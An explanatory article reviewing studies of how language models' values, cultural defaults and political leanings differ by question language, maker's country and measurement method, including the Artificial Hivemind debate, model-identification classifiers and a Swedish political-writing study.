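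### Alike in one language, different in another

Models can look alike within each language even if each one changes from one language to the next. In the example with two models and divorce, both look liberal when tested in English and moderate when tested in Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models tended to shift together on the political topics. The average of the other ten models partly predicted how one model's leanings varied across languages, with a correlation of 0.61.

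In a second analysis, Haslett and colleagues compared the effects of question language and country of origin on Chinese and American models. On World Values Survey questions, switching from English to Chinese narrowed the gap between a model's similarity to Americans and its similarity to Chinese people by about 0.08, while being made in China narrowed it by about 0.02. Language had the larger effect, but neither came close to closing the gap. If the team had asked the American models only in English and the Chinese models only in Chinese, most of the language effect would have looked like an effect of origin.

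The language of the question affects some models more than others. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that matching the language to the country clearly affected how well EuroLLM, a European model, agreed with survey respondents, with correlations of up to 0.37. Qwen performed more evenly across languages.

The language of the question and the language of the reasoning may also have separate effects. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in one language and had them explain their reasoning in the same language or another. Between English and Chinese, the language of the reasoning contributed about twice as much variance as the language of the dilemma. A study that always changes both together can't separate these effects.

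### Could translation or refusals explain the differences?

Translating a question may change its meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives the example of "having casual sex", which the official German questionnaire renders as intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one as sex outside marriage. A model with a single fixed view could reasonably answer differently in English, German and Arabic. The translations could also explain why models shift together, since they all receive the same wording in each language.

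The political passages give the best estimate of how much wording matters. Replacing one word in the neutral prompt with a listed synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the score by 0.163, almost twice as much as changing the model (0.085). Changing the language moved it by 0.284. Part of the language effect may well come from wording, but translation could explain all of it only if a new translation mattered much more than a change of synonym.

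Other evidence also suggests that translation doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. In Han and Liu's study, the questions in simplified and traditional Chinese came from the mainland and Taiwanese surveys. If separate teams translated them, the similar results for the two scripts are hard to attribute to chance differences in wording. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided translation in one test by using dilemmas and majority judgments collected separately in each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the local majority, 13 open models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain that gap, but weaker comprehension of Hindi could, in which case the gap wouldn't reflect a difference in values.

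Refusals also distort comparisons, because they change which models and questions remain in the data. GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of the prompts in English but only 36% in Persian, while Qwen answered every prompt in all 11 languages. Five of Haslett and colleagues' 20 models were excluded from the main analysis because each had at least one WVS question, such as the one on abortion, that it never answered. When the prompt gave the models a nationality, all but three answered, and the same questions still accounted for the tilt towards Americans.

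Missing questions can't easily explain Han and Liu's clusters either. The mainland survey omits some sensitive questions, so the simplified Chinese version was shorter. The traditional Chinese version didn't have this gap, yet its answers were still closer to the simplified Chinese ones than to the English ones. In the political writing test, language remained the largest source of variation after the team removed the 790 refusals, about 1% of the passages.

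### Where the maker's country matters

On politically sensitive subjects, refusals can be the difference a researcher is looking for, although they are a nuisance in all these checks. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. In the political writing test, the difference between languages was the larger one. That test used general topics such as democracy and immigration, and its prompts named no government.

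The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in ability or markets can't fully explain it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tightens the comparison by changing only the setting of a request. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Neither study can show that regulation is the cause, because a model's origin also determines much of its training data and design.

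The WVS comparisons could easily miss this difference. Haslett and colleagues note that some WVS questions, including ones on security and political regimes, have no answers from Chinese respondents. A comparison with Chinese people therefore has to leave out some of the subjects on which Chinese models are most likely to differ from other models.

Counting only refusals can also hide differences between models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, mostly on politically sensitive pictures. They counted how often a response advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by calling detention facilities in Xinjiang vocational training centres. The Chinese models did this 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the other two, depending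 on which AI judge scored the responses. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such a response, with an increase in every model. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while the official account became more frequent, so a researcher who measured only refusals would conclude that Qwen was becoming more like Western models.

Models from the same country can also differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and scored how favourable each description was. The results differed by region and by language, but American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models divided into internationally and domestically focused ones. A study that represents China by the models best known abroad may therefore find less of a national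 difference than one that includes models made for the domestic market. Even models from the same maker can differ. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that Llama 2 models of different sizes differed more from each other than Llama 2 did from Mixtral, a French model.

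## Do models look more alike in what they write than in surveys?

A survey question fixes the subject and the possible answers. A request for a metaphor, a speech or advice leaves open what the response brings up, which examples it uses, how much it hedges and whether it helps at all. Two models that both answer 7 out of 10 to a survey question might write very different essays on the same subject. They might also share habits that no survey covers, such as comparing time to a river.

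Researchers have to turn text into numbers before they can compare it. They use similarity scores, classifiers trained to recognise each model, or other language models as judges. Each method detects some differences and misses others, so two studies of similar text can reach opposite conclusions.

### The river of time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known case for sameness. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 of them and had 25 models answer each one 50 times at temperature 1. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then converted every answer. The similarity of two lists x and y is

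cosine similarity = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

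Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that random pairs are too weak a baseline. An answer about a new religion and one about oxygen in the air share no topic or vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike. As a stricter baseline, they took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. In practice, the scale therefore starts at about 0.7, and the least similar models in the original study are about as close as two answers with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

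Some convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. In the original data, 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

Counting ideas shows the overlap more clearly than cosine similarity does. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two of them picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time (0.851²).

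Even this count depends on which answers are included and how metaphors are grouped. The team also calculated an effective number of metaphors, meaning how many equally common ones would give the same variety. It was 6.2 for all the answers, but 1.9 without those that offered several metaphors. The judge also listed river, tide and ocean separately, and would have found less variety if it had grouped them as water.

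Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried. People have also used the river metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study has a human baseline to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Another of the original measurements shows how far the models are from being interchangeable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted the models that had written them. The average was about 8. If each model kept to its own kind of answer, the count would be 1. If the answers carried no trace of who wrote them, it would be about

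25 × (1 − (24 ÷ 25)⁵⁰) ≈ 22

so the models overlap a good deal, but their answers still carry a strong trace of their origin.

### Why Japan?

Questions that leave out a detail can also reveal what models have in common. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture in each of 24 languages, or 31,680 questions per model. A typical question was "What traditional dances exist?", and the prompt told the model to choose the place itself. A judge model identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

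The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The table shows how often they did so, and how often they referred to Japan and the United States when the language was official in neither.

| Model | Own-language countries | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
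| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

All eight models referred to Japan and the United States more often than to any other foreign country. A researcher who recorded only these top two countries would find the models identical, but the ratio of references to the two differs between models. Qwen referred to Japan almost four times as often as to the United States, while Command R referred to the United States more than twice as often as to Japan.

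Overall, there was only one reference to Japan for every 19 questions, so "obsessed" is too strong a word for the combined results. In English, though, the eight models referred to Japan 2,893 times in response to 10,560 questions, or 27%. All the countries where English is official, including the United States and India, together accounted for 31%. In Hausa, the same questions produced only 30 references to Japan.

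A model can use Japan as an example without sharing Japanese values, or even knowing them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models' advice with World Values Survey answers and found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all treated Japan as more collectivist than its survey answers suggest, which may reflect old stereotypes in the training text. Models can also default to a different country. In the everyday-norms study by Eriksson and colleagues, their default was close to their own picture of the United States.

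Another method makes the defaults look different from model to model. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) added "I am from [country]" to a conversation and counted how often the model's answer changed. Naming the United States changed the most answers for a Qwen and a Gemma model, while naming China changed the most for a Gemini model. The margins of error were wide, so these are only tendencies.

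The result also depends on the judge's instructions. In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study, the judge listed up to five places that an answer mentioned or implied. The judge in *Location Not Found* (2026) ignored answers that a model gave only for comparison. If a model explained tipping in Denmark by contrasting it with the United States, the first judge could count both countries and the second only Denmark.

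### Which model wrote this?

Models' writing can differ enough for a classifier to tell which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

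They then altered the texts to find out what gave the models away, training a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 97.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
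| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Many of the clues are trivial. ChatGPT favours "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favours "according to" and "based on". The first word of an answer, or even part of it, was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. But the method doesn't find differences everywhere. When the team tried to separate answers that one Llama model had produced with different sampling methods, accuracy never exceeded 60%, and guessing would have given 50%.

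A classifier can identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy by combining many small differences. Suppose one model uses a certain word in 55% of its texts and another uses it in 45%. Guessing the author from that word alone will be right 55% of the time. With 100 such words, each independent of the others, one model uses 55 of them in a typical text and the other 45, with a standard deviation of about 5. A dividing line at 50 is one standard deviation from each average, so guesses are right 84% of the time. With 400 such words, the line is two standard deviations from each average and accuracy reaches 98%.

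### Can models be easy to tell apart and still agree?

Suppose a user asks two models whether to accept a job in another city. Both recommend taking it, but one begins with "Certainly!" and gives a bulleted list, while the other begins with "Based on what you describe" and writes two paragraphs. A classifier could use these differences to identify which model wrote an answer almost every time, even if the two models made the same recommendation to every user. Two answers can also have nearly the same words and style but make opposite recommendations, as in "The council should build the bridge" and "The council should not build the bridge."

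So the classifier's high accuracy doesn't contradict the sameness of the metaphors. A claim about the models' style or advice needs a measure of that specific property. Pourdavood's advice-seeking prompts and Huang and colleagues' 3,000 dilemmas measure what the models advise.

The results for paraphrases and summaries show that models differ in more than wording. But paraphrases and translations can keep the order of the points and the amount of detail. Summaries remove more of this, and the accuracy of 58% is still far above the 20% expected from guessing. Some of the difference must therefore be in the content, but it could be in which facts a model includes rather than which values it favours.

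Post-training may make models both more distinctive and more alike. The classifier told four open models apart with 87.3% accuracy before post-training and 96.3% after it, although the two tests used different prompts. But Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that the shared cultural preferences first became clear after supervised fine-tuning. The effect may depend largely on the training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT-written conversations, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

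Classifiers can also exaggerate similarity. When the team trained one without any text from Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it had to pick the closest model in its training data, even if that model wasn't close. A model's nearest country on the cultural map has the same limitation.

### When two values conflict

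Requests that force a model to choose between values test more directly whether models hold the same ones. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write hundreds of thousands of these requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The model has to choose between following the instructions and protecting the business from a bad decision.

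Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and an automated step matched each model's answer to that range. The team used this method because judges that assign numbers directly are often inconsistent. Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, calculated for each value, and the larger figure is used.

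Out of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced wide divergence. The first figure is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems, because twelve models form 66 pairs and a request is counted even if only one pair disagrees. In principle, a typical pair could agree on about 99% of the requests. For the requests they studied most closely, Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 1.5 points for the standard deviation of the models' scores. One model can push a request over that threshold, since eleven scores of 0 and one of 6 have a standard deviation of 1.7.

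The requests were also meant to be difficult. The team added versions in which the user already strongly favors one value, which gives a model that disagrees more reason to push back. The results therefore show how often models disagree on difficult requests, not in ordinary use. Models from the same company can also have different priorities. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least three points apart on 21,953 requests, even after the team removed near-duplicates.

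Some preferences differed by company. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. Claude 4 Opus identified these differences after being told to name the values that each model expressed distinctively. A judge with that instruction will look for contrasts even when the answers are mostly alike, so the result is better evidence of how the models differ than of how much they differ.

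Judges can also disagree with one another. When three models checked whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules, any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. That task differed from scoring values, but the result shows how much a verdict can depend on which model judges the text.

### Six models and a Swedish election

Only Grok stood out significantly when six models wrote about Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's October announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The underlying study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative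 version, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each text supported the proposal, opposed it, balanced the two sides or was a refusal. A model's position on a proposal is the average score of the texts it wrote from neutral prompts, on a scale from −2 (completely opposed) to +2 (completely supportive). The team compared these positions in two ways and averaged each model's comparisons with the five others.

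| Model | Average correlation with the others | Average distance from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

Grok's positions correlate least with those of the other models, but GPT's are the furthest away by distance. GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, which pulled its positions towards zero without changing their order much. Grok supported a different set of proposals. For example, it scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. The announcement is therefore right if its claim is about which proposals a model favours, but GPT stands out more in how readily it takes sides.

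GPT and Grok were 0.568 apart, the largest gap between any two models. This and the table imply that the other four were on average 0.39 from GPT, 0.30 from Grok and 0.18 from one another. The 0.18 gap may be too small for the test to resolve. On whether to introduce a third legal gender, Grok's 74 usable texts had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the standard error of their average is about 0.15. With errors of that size, two models with the same views would differ by about 0.17 on average by chance. That estimate is probably high, because Grok was unusually divided on that proposal and all the models had the same 77 tasks, but chance could still account for most of the 0.18.

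An average also hides how much a model's texts differ. On a third legal gender, 11 of Grok's texts argued only in favour, 20 argued only against, and most of the rest were balanced or mostly against. Its average position was −0.46, which looks like mild opposition.

The "middle ground" also needs careful interpretation, because a model could end up there either by supporting every proposal, from the left and the right alike, or by never taking a side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. But the team's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support.

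All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the one with the mildest positions. The actual distances were all between 1.45 and 1.92.

The judge's accuracy is still uncertain. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for two people to code independently, but that check is not complete. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, might also rate texts by the related Gemini 2.5 Pro differently from the rest. When prompts asked for a particular side, the judge classified 83% to 93% of the texts meant to support the proposal as supportive, and 97% to 99% of those meant to oppose it as opposed. These results suggest that the judge can separate clear support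 from clear opposition, but they don't show how well it separates a balanced text from a mildly supportive one.

Other tests of political text differ on which model is the exception. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation where it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in 93% of cases. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80%, and even Grok leaned left more often than not. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that Grok was the exception.

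Results differ again when users ask chatbots whom to vote for. The chatbots in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) tended to favour certain parties. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots in Spain mostly avoided recommending one, but that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. Yet ChatGPT's underlying model had written the most balanced texts of the six models in the Swedish study.
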